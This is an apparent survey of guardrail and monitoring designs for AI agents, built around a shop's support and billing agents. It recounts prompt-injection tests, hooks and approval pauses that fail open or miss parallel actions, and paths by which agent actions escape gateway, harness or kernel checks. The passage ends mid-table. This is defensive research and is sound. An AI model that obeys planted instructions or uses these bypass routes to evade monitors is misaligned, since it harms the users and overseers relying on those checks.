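| Part of the grant | Support agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | resolve dispute | resolve dispute / delivery fee |
| Data | order record, past tickets | order record |
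| Operations | read, send, delegate | read, send |
| Destinations | customer reply, payment system | customer reply, payment system |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

A monitor outside the model checks every action that would move data against the agent's grant. It allows the action only if the agent holds the grant, the grant covers the action's purpose, data, operation and destination, and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it. If the billing agent tries to follow a planted instruction to send the order record to an outside address, the monitor blocks the transfer because the address isn't among the grant's destinations. If the customer withdraws the dispute, revoking the support agent's grant also cancels the billing agent's, even if the billing agent's task is still waiting in a queue.

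The grant lists data and destinations separately, so an agent may send any listed data to any listed destination. The support agent in the table could therefore put another customer's ticket into the reply, but the billing agent couldn't because its grant doesn't include past tickets.

The monitor needs a trusted component to write the first grant and trusted data sources to label the data. Mistakes in the grant or the labels are serious. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of 45 test attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as designed.

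### What DelegateGuard stopped

The main test with a live model used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and following up with a customer. The researchers planted instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents, and connected the agents in three ways. This gave 45 runs with an attack, which they paired with 45 runs without one. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. A current model might follow fewer planted instructions, but the monitor's rules don't depend on the model.

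Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. The monitor blocked no legitimate action, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks.

All nine leaks came from code review. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attack on code review succeeded and every attack on the other four workflows failed. The code-review agent's job was to post a comment on a repository, where outsiders could read it. An agent that followed the planted instructions could put the details of a secret vulnerability in its comment, and the monitor allowed this because the agent had permission to post there.

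Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot avoid this problem if its decision depends only on the agent, purpose, data label, operation, destination and chain of grants. When those details match, it must give the same answer for a harmless comment and for one containing a secret. Stopping the second comment requires checking its content. But when the researchers blocked any message containing the secret, whatever its destination, the agents completed only 20% of ordinary tasks, because many required sending the protected data to the right person. The researchers recommend using grants for every action and adding content checks at destinations that outsiders can read.

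The monitor has to check every attempt, because a model may retry a denied action and could leak data if the retry went unchecked. In one email run, the model tried to send a private thread to an outside web address, and the monitor denied it and returned the reason. The model then had one turn to revise its plan but proposed the same transmission again, which the monitor also denied.

Tracking delegation may not explain all of the fall from 38 leaks to 9. In a separate test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations reduced the share of leaking runs from 73% to 20%, the same as DelegateGuard. Tracking delegation did help in ten other cases, all of which DelegateGuard denied and the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. A shop that only wants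 to keep data away from outside addresses could start with the list, but it would need something like DelegateGuard to stop a billing agent from acting on a dispute that the customer has withdrawn.

Both approaches work only on actions that pass through the check. Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and new delegations all go through the monitor. They recommend a network policy that stops agents from opening their own connections.

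## If a hook exists, does it stop the action?

Even if the shop has put a blocking check on every step that allows one, a harmful action can still go through when a check finishes too late or breaks, or when no code ever calls it. The shop's configuration would look complete in each case.

### Guardrails that finish too late

By default, OpenAI's SDK starts an agent's input guardrails at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools when a guardrail rejects the message. Suppose the shop's input guardrail is a second language model that looks for attempts to manipulate the agent, and a customer tries to talk the agent into an undeserved refund. With made-up but plausible timings, the run might go like this:

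| Time | Input guardrail | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | starts checking the message | starts its first model call |
| 0.9 s | still checking | requests a refund |
| 1.0 s | still checking | starts the refund tool |
| 1.3 s | still checking | has issued the refund |
| 1.6 s | rejects the message | stops with an error |

The shop lost the money even though the guardrail classified the message correctly. The shop's application received an error, which a developer might take to mean that nothing happened.

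Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the SDK wait for the guardrail before it calls the model. The agent then never requests the refund, but every honest customer waits an extra 1.6 seconds. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more. The parallel default wastes some tokens at worst if an agent can only look things up, but an agent that can issue refunds should wait for the guardrail.

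A guardrail on the refund tool doesn't have this problem, because it always runs before the tool does. But it examines only the proposed call, not the customer's message.

Claude Code also lets developers run a hook in the background, and a background hook can't block anything. A script can also fail to block by accident. Anthropic warns that if a script hands the decision to a background process and then exits, Claude Code may stop reading before the denial arrives and let the tool call go ahead.

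Running guardrails in parallel with each other carries a different risk. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that results can be wrong when one guardrail changes the input while others are checking it. If one of the shop's guardrails removes card numbers and another looks for manipulation, what each one examines can depend on which finishes first.

### What an approval pause holds back

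Because OpenAI describes an approval as pausing the run, a developer could reasonably conclude that the agent does nothing else until someone decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this and similar expectations, which the paper sets out as a contract with four clauses:

- **Approval:** no gated action takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
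- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** after the caller learns that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

No framework promises all this in a specification. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and advice for developers. Khan describes violations as mismatches with expectations and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide which are bugs.

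The tests used no language model, because a framework's pause should work the same way no matter what proposed the action. Each test was a small workflow made of ordinary functions. Each function that stood for an action added an entry to a log when it ran, so the log showed when and how often the action happened. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation.

The six frameworks differ in how they run work in parallel. LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, run an agent as a graph of steps. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, while Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between agents. In OpenAI's SDK, the model can request several tool calls in one turn. CrewAI, which organises agents into teams with assigned roles, collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

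| Framework | Another action took effect during an approval pause | An action ran twice after the run resumed | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
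| CrewAI 1.15.1 | no such pause | not tested | yes | no, but it took effect past the deadline |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In all five frameworks with an approval pause, the pause held back one branch of the work while an action on a parallel branch went ahead. Suppose the support agent's model requests two things in the same turn: a refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer that her refund is on its way, which doesn't. The harness holds the refund and sends the email. Staff then reject the refund, but the customer has already received the email. A faster reviewer couldn't have prevented this, because in Khan's tests the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver a decision.

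The other failures have more specific causes. LangGraph restarts a step from the beginning when a run resumes, so an action before the approval in the same step happens twice. The frameworks that passed this test save completed work instead. In the Python frameworks, cancellation failed for tools running in a separate thread. OpenAI's SDK avoids one timeout problem by not allowing time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt.

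Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, an engine that records completed work so that a workflow can recover from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval. Temporal's documentation never suggests that parallel actions will wait too, so Khan doesn't count this as a broken expectation.

### Beside the approval or behind it

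In the approval tests, the action that went ahead was beside the approval, not behind it. Khan showed how much this matters by generating 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval each:

| Position of the action | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval on the same path | 0 of 363 |

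An approval therefore reliably held back everything that depended on it. The remedy is to place every consequential action after an approval or give it a separate one. In the shop, an email promising a refund needs the same approval as the refund.

The distinction also affects how to read Khan's results with live models. Khan wrote ten tasks that each offered one consequential tool and two tools that could only look things up. The question was how often a model would request the consequential action and a lookup in the same turn. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Khan then connected four models to LangGraph for the three tasks that most often led to this combination:

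| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (`deepseek-chat`) | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model produced the combination, the action took effect before anyone could decide. This happened because Khan's test graph put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the graph had put the action behind the approval, only harmless lookups would have run during the pause. The 215 runs show that models often request parallel calls and that a badly arranged graph will carry them out, but not that LangGraph runs an action without waiting for an approval placed in front of it.

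An attacker can make a model more likely to request a refund alongside lookups. Khan gave four models a support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The approval was again on a separate branch, and the refund went through during the pause in all 121 of these runs.

### How often this happens in ordinary tasks

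The combination was much rarer in tasks that Khan hadn't written. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The model requested a consequential action in 71 of the batches of calls, and none of those batches also contained a lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

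GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such batches, while Claude never did. These cases are closer to the shop's refund and email, where the parallel action does harm of its own. They may be more common when a task clearly calls for two actions. Khan chose five tasks of this kind, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both actions in a single turn in all 500 runs. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks also include at least two consequential actions, although an agent can take them one after the other.

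Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly from LangGraph users. Some describe actions that ran twice or continued after cancellation. None describes an action that went ahead while a person was deciding on another. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, but for now the evidence for this failure comes from Khan's tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

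### SoundGate

A framework could solve the problem by holding every action in a step until a person has decided on every approval in that step, but this would lose much of the benefit of running work in parallel. Or it could check each action against a record of pending decisions just before carrying it out. Khan takes the second approach but puts the record in a separate program, SoundGate, so that a company doesn't have to wait for every framework it uses to change.

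Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and a flag for whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected it, refuse it.
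4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool runs only after SoundGate releases the action. If the shop marks both the refund and the email as needing approval, SoundGate holds both, and staff can reject both. If the shop marks only the refund, rule 5 releases the email at once, while the refund is still waiting. SoundGate makes each marked action wait for its own decision, however the framework schedules the work, but it doesn't freeze the whole run.

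The choice of key also matters. If the shop's code creates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeated refund. If the key is just the order number, SoundGate will block a legitimate second partial refund on the same order during the same run. A key that combines the order with the item would avoid both problems in most cases.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested whether SoundGate interfered with ordinary work, using 20 shop conversations from τ-bench and approving each action automatically. SoundGate released all 20 actions and typically added about a millisecond to each. If people had to approve the actions, their decisions would add far more delay.

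All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every tool with an outside effect must contact SoundGate before it acts. The code around each tool is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it, and one forgotten tool can act unchecked. Khan formally verified a model of the gate's decision rules and found two bugs in the process, but the proofs don't cover a tool that never contacts the gate. Khan therefore recommends also using the operating system to restrict what tools can reach, so that a forgotten tool fails instead of acting.

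SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it, and an operation with several external steps needs a separate decision for each. If a staff member approves a payment authorisation but later rejects the charge, the authorisation still stands.

### When the check breaks

SoundGate fails closed, which means a tool that can't reach it doesn't act. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open unless a developer changes a setting, so an action can go ahead even when its hook fails.

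Suppose the shop runs its agent on Claude Code, with a script that checks each refund before it happens. When the script ends, it returns an exit code, a number that indicates how it finished. It can also print a decision in JSON, a structured text format. According to Anthropic, the result depends on both:

| What happens to the hook | By default | With `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
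| Exits with code 0 and no decision | refund proceeds | refund proceeds |
| Exits with code 0 and a valid JSON denial | blocked | blocked |
| Exits with code 2 | blocked | blocked |
| Exits with code 1 and prints nothing | refund proceeds | blocked |
| Never starts because its path is mistyped | refund proceeds | blocked |
| Runs past its time limit | refund proceeds | blocked |
| Exits with code 0 and malformed JSON | refund proceeds | blocked |
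| Exits with code 0 and a JSON denial after a stray line of text | refund proceeds | refund proceeds |

Where the table says that the refund proceeds, Claude Code's permission system can still stop it. The hook just has no effect.

The easiest mistake is to use exit code 1 to block an action. Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure, so a developer might use it to refuse a refund. Claude Code treats it as an error in the hook and proceeds with the refund. A mistyped path at least produces an error notice, which Anthropic advises developers to look for the first time a policy hook runs. If a hook hangs, Claude Code waits ten minutes by default and then lets the refund through.

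The `onFailure` setting, which needs version 2.1.295 or later, closes most of these gaps. It works for hooks that run a script or call a web service, and a web service that is down or returns an error also counts as a failure. It doesn't help with the last row of the table. If the shell prints a greeting when it starts, the greeting can end up in front of the hook's JSON. Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text, which doesn't count as a failure, so the denial is lost. Using exit code 2 to refuse a refund avoids this.

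The default response to a failed hook can differ between computers. On Windows without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, some hooks that run before a tool call block the call if they fail. Once someone installs Git Bash and Claude Code finds it, the call proceeds despite the same failure. An explicit `onFailure` setting removes this difference.

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets a developer's program use the same harness, with functions as hooks. Anthropic says that, by default, a function that crashes before a tool call lets the call proceed, but one that times out blocks it. If the shop turned its script into a function, a timeout would therefore start blocking refunds. The SDK has its own `onFailure` setting, but it works only if the error escapes the function. Many programmers catch errors and return an empty result to keep a program running, but a hook that returns an empty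 result does not block the call.

### The case for each default

Microsoft chose the opposite default for the policy engine in its Agent Governance Toolkit, which also includes MemoryGuard. Under *ADR 0013* (2026), Microsoft's record of the decision, any unexpected error while the engine evaluates a rule blocks the action, and no setting can change this. Microsoft acknowledges that failing open is simpler and avoids blocking legitimate actions. Its main objection to failing open is that an attacker who can cause an error, for example by sending malformed data or overloading the system, could get past every rule.

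Microsoft also argues that people fix fail-closed errors faster. If a bad rule blocks every refund, customers complain and someone repairs it the same day, but if the rule lets every refund through, the shop may not find out until it checks its accounts.

The strongest case for failing open is that some hooks don't enforce anything. Claude Code users also write hooks to format code, keep logs and send notifications, and a broken notification script shouldn't stop a programmer's work. Failing closed can also make matters worse at the end of a turn, when a blocking hook sends Claude back to keep working. If a broken hook blocked there, Claude would have to continue even though it can't repair the hook. Anthropic therefore doesn't apply the `onFailure` setting to end-of-turn hooks.

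Failing closed also makes the agent depend on the check. If the shop's refund check runs on a web service that goes down for an hour, the agent can't issue refunds during that time. An attacker who can crash the service can also block refunds. This is probably acceptable for refunds, since staff can issue urgent ones by hand. A hook that only logs the agent's searches can fail open, unless a later rule depends on the log.

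Anthropic suggests testing the setting by pointing the hook at a missing script, so the check can't run, and then asking Claude Code for a harmless command. Claude Code should refuse to run the command.

### Detectors that no code calls

Failing closed doesn't help if no code calls the check. In April 2026, Microsoft checked version 1.1.0 of its toolkit against OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications and found detectors for nine of them. For six of the risks, though, the toolkit had detectors that were not connected to the code that can stop an agent.

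| Component | What it looks for | What its result does |
|---|---|---|
| `PromptInjectionDetector` | attempts to override the agent's instructions | nothing, because no adapter calls it before a step |
| `RateLimiter` | too many requests in a short time | nothing, because no adapter uses it |
| `TokenBudgetTracker` | excessive token use | sends a warning but never blocks |
| `ScopeGuard` | changes to too many files or lines | gives advice that no other code checks |
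| `MCPSecurityScanner` | deceptive or altered MCP tools | doesn't affect which tool calls the toolkit's gateway allows |
| Check after each step | output that differs sharply from earlier output | reports the difference but always allows the step |

`PromptInjectionDetector` fails closed, treating any error during its scan as a critical threat, but no adapter calls it. Another rule blocks actions when the agent's confidence is below 0.8, but no adapter supplies a confidence value, so the rule never applies. A person can trigger the toolkit's emergency stop from the command line, but none of the detectors can.

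Microsoft says the separation is deliberate, so that each company can decide which findings should block an agent. This is reasonable, because an inaccurate detector that blocked by default would stop legitimate work. But Microsoft also concludes that the toolkit should include optional connections so that each company doesn't have to write its own. It recommends checking the rate limit first and inspecting content last, so that the toolkit doesn't spend time scanning requests it would refuse anyway.

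The toolkit does enforce some rules. It can block tools that aren't on an approved list, limit the number of calls and require human approval. Its adapter for Microsoft Agent Framework can also stop an agent when it detects abnormal behaviour. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that the toolkit, when used with that framework, checks every tool call, resource access and message between agents against policy before it happens. That statement describes what the policy engine covers, so it doesn't establish that every detector runs.

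Microsoft's assessment is unusually candid for an internal one. It cites specific lines of code and tests whether each protection can be bypassed. In a separate comparison with OWASP's list for agents, Microsoft checks only whether a capability exists, and it expects stricter testing to find similar gaps there. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an overview on another documentation site, says the toolkit covers all ten risks on the agent list. A buyer should ask whether such a claim means that the protections exist or that they were tested for bypasses.

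Public documentation from later in 2026 doesn't show that Microsoft has closed the gap. In June, the toolkit's integration tutorial described the check before a model call as enforcing token limits, time limits and blocked patterns. The adapter specification, also online that month, adds checks such as human approval but includes none of the detectors in the table. According to Microsoft, the check after each step still only reports differences in output. This is weak evidence about the current code, because the specification is a draft dated July 2025. Microsoft's *Changelog* page, which might have settled the matter, was still empty in June.

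The toolkit has also changed a good deal since the assessment, reaching version 3.7.0 by July. It now includes the Agent Control Specification, but developers still have to connect a detector to one of its hook points. The shop can check this connection the same way it checks for hooks that never run, by sending a harmless message that the detector should catch.

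## How much can be checked from each place a guardrail can sit?

The shop could check the refund at step 8 in three places. A hook in the harness receives the name of the refund tool, the order number, the amount and the conversation so far. If the refund tool runs on a separate server, the shop can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway relays requests from the harness, so it receives the order number and amount too. The shop could also put a check in the operating-system kernel, which every program relies on to open files, start other programs and use the network. This check can detect that the harness has opened a connection to the payment company, but the request is encrypted, and the kernel's records don't show which tool or customer it concerns.

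The kernel check has the least information, but the fewest actions escape it. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out which actions escape a check at each position.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

The paper lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, such as a tool call, a direct network connection or a job set to run later. The list was drawn from real harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates, but nothing proves that it is complete.

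Their eight designs range from a harness with no guardrail to a check in the kernel. Three use a gateway. The plain version relays HTTP requests to tool servers, such as MCP servers. A stricter version also blocks every other outgoing network connection, and the strictest also relays requests to tool servers on the same machine. Three more check inside the harness, using its permission settings, those settings plus a gateway, or a policy engine. The results for these three are identical, so they share a column in the table. "Depends" means the result varies with how a company sets up the system.

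| Group | Path | Plain gateway | Plus blocked exits | Plus local tool servers | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness process | Function tool that changes only memory | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Harness process | File or other system operation by the harness itself | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Started programs | Program that ends before the tool call returns | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
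| Started programs | Program that keeps running afterwards | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Network | Direct connection | bypassed | prevented | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Network | Connection to a helper program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool servers | Call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
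| Tool servers | Call to a local server through a pipe | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool servers | Call to a local server by another local channel | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool servers | Call made by another tool's code | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation | Work passed to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
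| Deferred work | Job left for a scheduler or background service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| No tool call | Action the harness takes from the model's text alone | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| No tool call | Request to a tool server for something other than a tool | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| No tool call | Request from a tool server to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

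A guardrail in a plain gateway always checks one path, while one in the harness always checks five and one in the kernel always checks 13. Every design with less coverage than the kernel misses five paths: system operations by the harness itself, programs that outlive the tool call, helper programs on the same machine, scheduled jobs, and requests from tool servers. A kernel guardrail always covers four of these, but it covers a scheduled job only if the job later triggers one of the guardrail's hooks.

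Combining designs below the kernel can add coverage to a guardrail. Harness permissions combined with a gateway that blocks other exits would check five paths and prevent a sixth, which neither does alone. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that such combinations add information but not coverage, which is true of the five paths but too strong in general.

### What the runs tested

The matrix comes from reasoning about the designs. To find out what a particular product covers, guardscope starts with the product's source code. For each path, it works through a checklist of what the product would have to intercept, then records a verdict (checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain) and the files that support it.

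Next, guardscope runs 15 fixed actions on a real deployment. A script replays them without a language model, so every run is the same. Before counting anything, guardscope attempts an action that the policy must deny and waits for the refusal to appear in the guardrail's log. Otherwise, a guardrail that was still starting up would look like one with gaps. A separate sensor records what the kernel did during the run, and guardscope checks the guardrail's log against that record. If the log lists a file write as denied, the write must not appear in the kernel's record.

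Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with a harness called Pi. Their main gateway came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and their kernel guardrail came from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened direct network connections.

| Design | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
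|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | bypassed | bypassed |
| Plain gateway | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | bypassed |
| Plus blocked exits | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Plus local tool servers | checked | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Harness (all three designs) | checked | bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | bypassed | seven checked, one bypassed |

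The gateway and harness results match the matrix, and replacing Pi with OpenClaw did not change the plain gateway's counts. But the 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths, so the other 11 rows of the matrix, which include every "depends" entry, are untested.

The 13 paths given for the kernel are the most a guardrail there could check with hooks in all the right places. ActPlane fell well short of that, missing all seven tool calls. It also missed a message sent by UDP, a network protocol that needs no connection, because of a documented gap in its hooks. It was also harder to set up because it failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

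The harness designs and ActPlane missed mostly different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, and blocking other exits would have prevented the remaining one. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness enforcement with kernel monitoring, but they did not run the two together.

Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products into their eight designs, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and only one product, ActPlane, checked actions in the kernel.

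### File tools and started programs

Two entries in the matrix seem to conflict with other evidence. According to the matrix, system operations by the harness itself, such as Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files, bypass every check in the harness. But Claude Code runs its hooks before those tools. Prempti, a guardrail described in CNCF's *Introducing Prempti policy and visibility for AI coding agents* (2026), uses such a hook to stop an agent from writing to the folder that holds its user's cloud credentials.

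Guardscope counts the operation, not the request for it. A hook can check a request to edit a file, but the tool's code then opens the file, and nothing in the harness checks what that code does. This matters only if the code does something other than what the request describes, such as writing to a second file or following a link to a different file.

The matrix does not apply this distinction consistently. It counts a program that a tool starts as checked, because the check on the tool call covers the program's work. By the same reasoning, a file tool's write and the shop's refund should count as checked too. But the refund tool's code connects to the payment company, and the matrix would class that as a direct connection that bypasses the harness, even if a tool guardrail checks every refund. A more useful reading of these rows is that the harness can't check what a tool's code does beyond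 the request.

The other apparent conflict concerns programs that an agent starts. According to the matrix, the harness checks these programs if they end before the tool call returns, but in the runs, the actions that started programs bypassed every harness design. None of the four paths used in the runs involved a program started by a tool call. Presumably, code in the harness process started these programs directly, without a tool call for a hook to check. The runs therefore neither contradict nor test this entry in the matrix.

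Even where an entry of "checked" is correct, the guardrail may see little of what an action does. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives the compile and run commands but, as CNCF acknowledges, nothing about what the program then does.

### Where the support agent's steps fall

Retrieval, embedding and hand-offs are not separate paths in guardscope. Which path they use depends on how the shop builds them.

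| Step | Closest path | Where a check could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Embedding by an outside service | direct connection | kernel (blocked exits can prevent it) |
| 3. Embedding by a service on the same machine | helper program | kernel |
| 4. Fixed pipeline, index on another machine | direct connection | kernel (blocked exits can prevent it) |
| 4. Search wrapped as a function tool | direct connection made by a tool call | harness (request and result), kernel (connection) |
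| 4. Search offered by a tool server over HTTP | tool-server call | gateway, harness, kernel |
| 4. Tickets offered by an MCP server as documents | request for something other than a tool | some gateways, kernel |
| 6. Hosted web search | none | the provider's servers |
| 10. Hand-off to the billing agent | delegation | depends on whether the agents share checks |

The nightly indexing job at step 1 has no path either, because the agent doesn't start it. A kernel guardrail on the same machine could cover the job only if the shop includes it in the guardrail's scope.

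The scheme counts effects, but the planted ticket does harm by entering the model's context. A kernel check on the search at step 4 can confirm that the harness contacted the index, but it can't examine the three tickets that came back. The matrix would therefore count the search as checked even though no check had examined the planted instructions. A gateway or harness hook that receives the search results can remove the ticket, although the matrix gives those positions less coverage.

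The kernel can't check a hand-off inside one harness. The hand-off changes which instructions and tools the model receives, and this doesn't require opening a file, starting a program or making a connection. The kernel can check only what the billing agent does afterwards, and only if that agent runs on the shop's machine.

### Gateways and blocked exits

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) presents a gateway as the single enforcement point for a company's agents and says that users can't bypass its controls. This is hard to reconcile with a matrix in which a plain gateway checks one of 15 paths. The claim can hold for calls to MCP servers if they all go through the gateway, but it doesn't cover requests that a tool's code sends directly to the payment company.

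*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another gateway, states this limit and offers ways to close the gap. One is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and give it no access to the host machine's files, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway can't reach anything outside that network.

The strongest remedy in *aiAuthZ* is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway. The agent's requests contain placeholders, which the gateway replaces with real credentials only after it has authorised the call. If the shop keeps the payment company's key there, another tool's code can't issue a refund by contacting the payment company directly, because it has no key. In guardscope's terms, the refund changes from bypassed to prevented. However, the gateway becomes a more valuable target because it holds all the secrets.

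Blocking other exits works best from outside the agent's own process. *enclawed* (2026) describes a harness that replaces its standard function for web requests with one that checks each destination against a list, and adds a layer for lower-level connections. But a separate program that the agent starts doesn't use the replacement function. For classified work, *enclawed* also requires the organisation to add controls in the kernel.

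Adding a gateway can also affect checks elsewhere. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways for MCP servers and divides such gateways into two types. One type puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, so a harness hook that matches the refund tool's old name may stop firing. The other gives the agent tools for finding other tools, so the agent's starting list no longer includes every tool it might call. The shop should therefore retest its harness hooks after installing a gateway.

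### Counting outcomes instead of tools

Blocking one path achieves little if another leads to the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts outcomes instead of tools. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and identifies the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. A participant might be the agent, its user or a second model that reviews requests.

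The analysis covered 13 configurations of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenCode has a Plan mode that restricts the agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the shell. The agent could produce the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode, all without anyone's approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

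In Codex, the permission setting mainly changed which outcomes needed the user's approval. An agent that had to ask for approval could still bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes, but 279 of those needed the user's approval. With full access, it could bring about all 599 alone. Adding sub-agents created more agents with the same powers and did not reduce what any of them could do.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish a check on requests, which allows or blocks each command, from a boundary such as a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach. They found that an agent could get some commands past the check on requests in both Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, the sandbox still protected files outside the project, so the agent could not delete them without a reviewer. OpenCode had no sandbox, so the agent could delete such files on its own. The researchers reported these findings privately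 to both developers.

These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers may have missed a way to reach an outcome. The counts also give every outcome equal weight and don't reflect how likely an agent is to cause it. Still, outcomes are a better starting point for the shop than its list of tools, so it should count the ways money can leave its account.

### Connecting an action to its purpose

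Kernel records contain file names, network addresses and the history of each process, but no tool names or conversations. They also include activity by unrelated programs. If one harness process serves all the shop's customers, a connection to the payment company could belong to any of their conversations.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to restore the missing information by linking the agent's exchanges with the model to events collected from the kernel. It reads the exchanges inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It then matches them to kernel events by checking which process started which, whether an event closely followed a model response, and whether a file name or address appears in both. A second language model reviews the combined record.

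In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The text made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack. Across three ordinary coding tasks, AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the running time. AgentSight only observes, so it can help staff investigate a leak but can't stop one.

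### ActPlane: rules in the kernel

ActPlane enforces rules as well as recording events. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. One of its example rules stops a coding agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. A hook on tool calls could look for the commit command, but it would miss a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane's hook runs whenever a program starts, so it catches the commit either way.

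A rule can send the agent a message, block an operation before it happens, or kill the program after the operation. Killing the program prevents further harm but may come too late to stop the first step.

Some rules depend on where data has been. ActPlane handles these by attaching labels to processes, files and network addresses. Suppose the shop stores its tickets in files on the agent's machine and wants to keep them from unapproved addresses. The rule would work like this:

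1. The retriever reads a ticket file, and ActPlane labels the process.
2. Any file that the process writes, and any program that it starts, receives the same label.
3. When a labelled process tries to open a connection, ActPlane compares the address with the shop's list and blocks the connection if the address isn't there.

The label normally stays on the process until the process exits. If one process serves every customer, a single ticket search restricts every customer's conversation. The shop could avoid this by running each conversation in a separate process.

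ActPlane can't apply the shop's $100 limit, because it doesn't examine the contents of files or messages. Zheng and colleagues studied the written instructions for coding agents in 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules. About 45% of the rules concerned events that ActPlane could check, another 38% required inspecting what a file contained, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style.

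They then tested ActPlane on 190 recorded sequences of actions, based on 38 of the rules. The agent broke a rule in 114 of the sequences and complied in the other 76. They counted a violation as corrected if the guardrail caught it and the agent then followed the rule.

| Guardrail | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sequences wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
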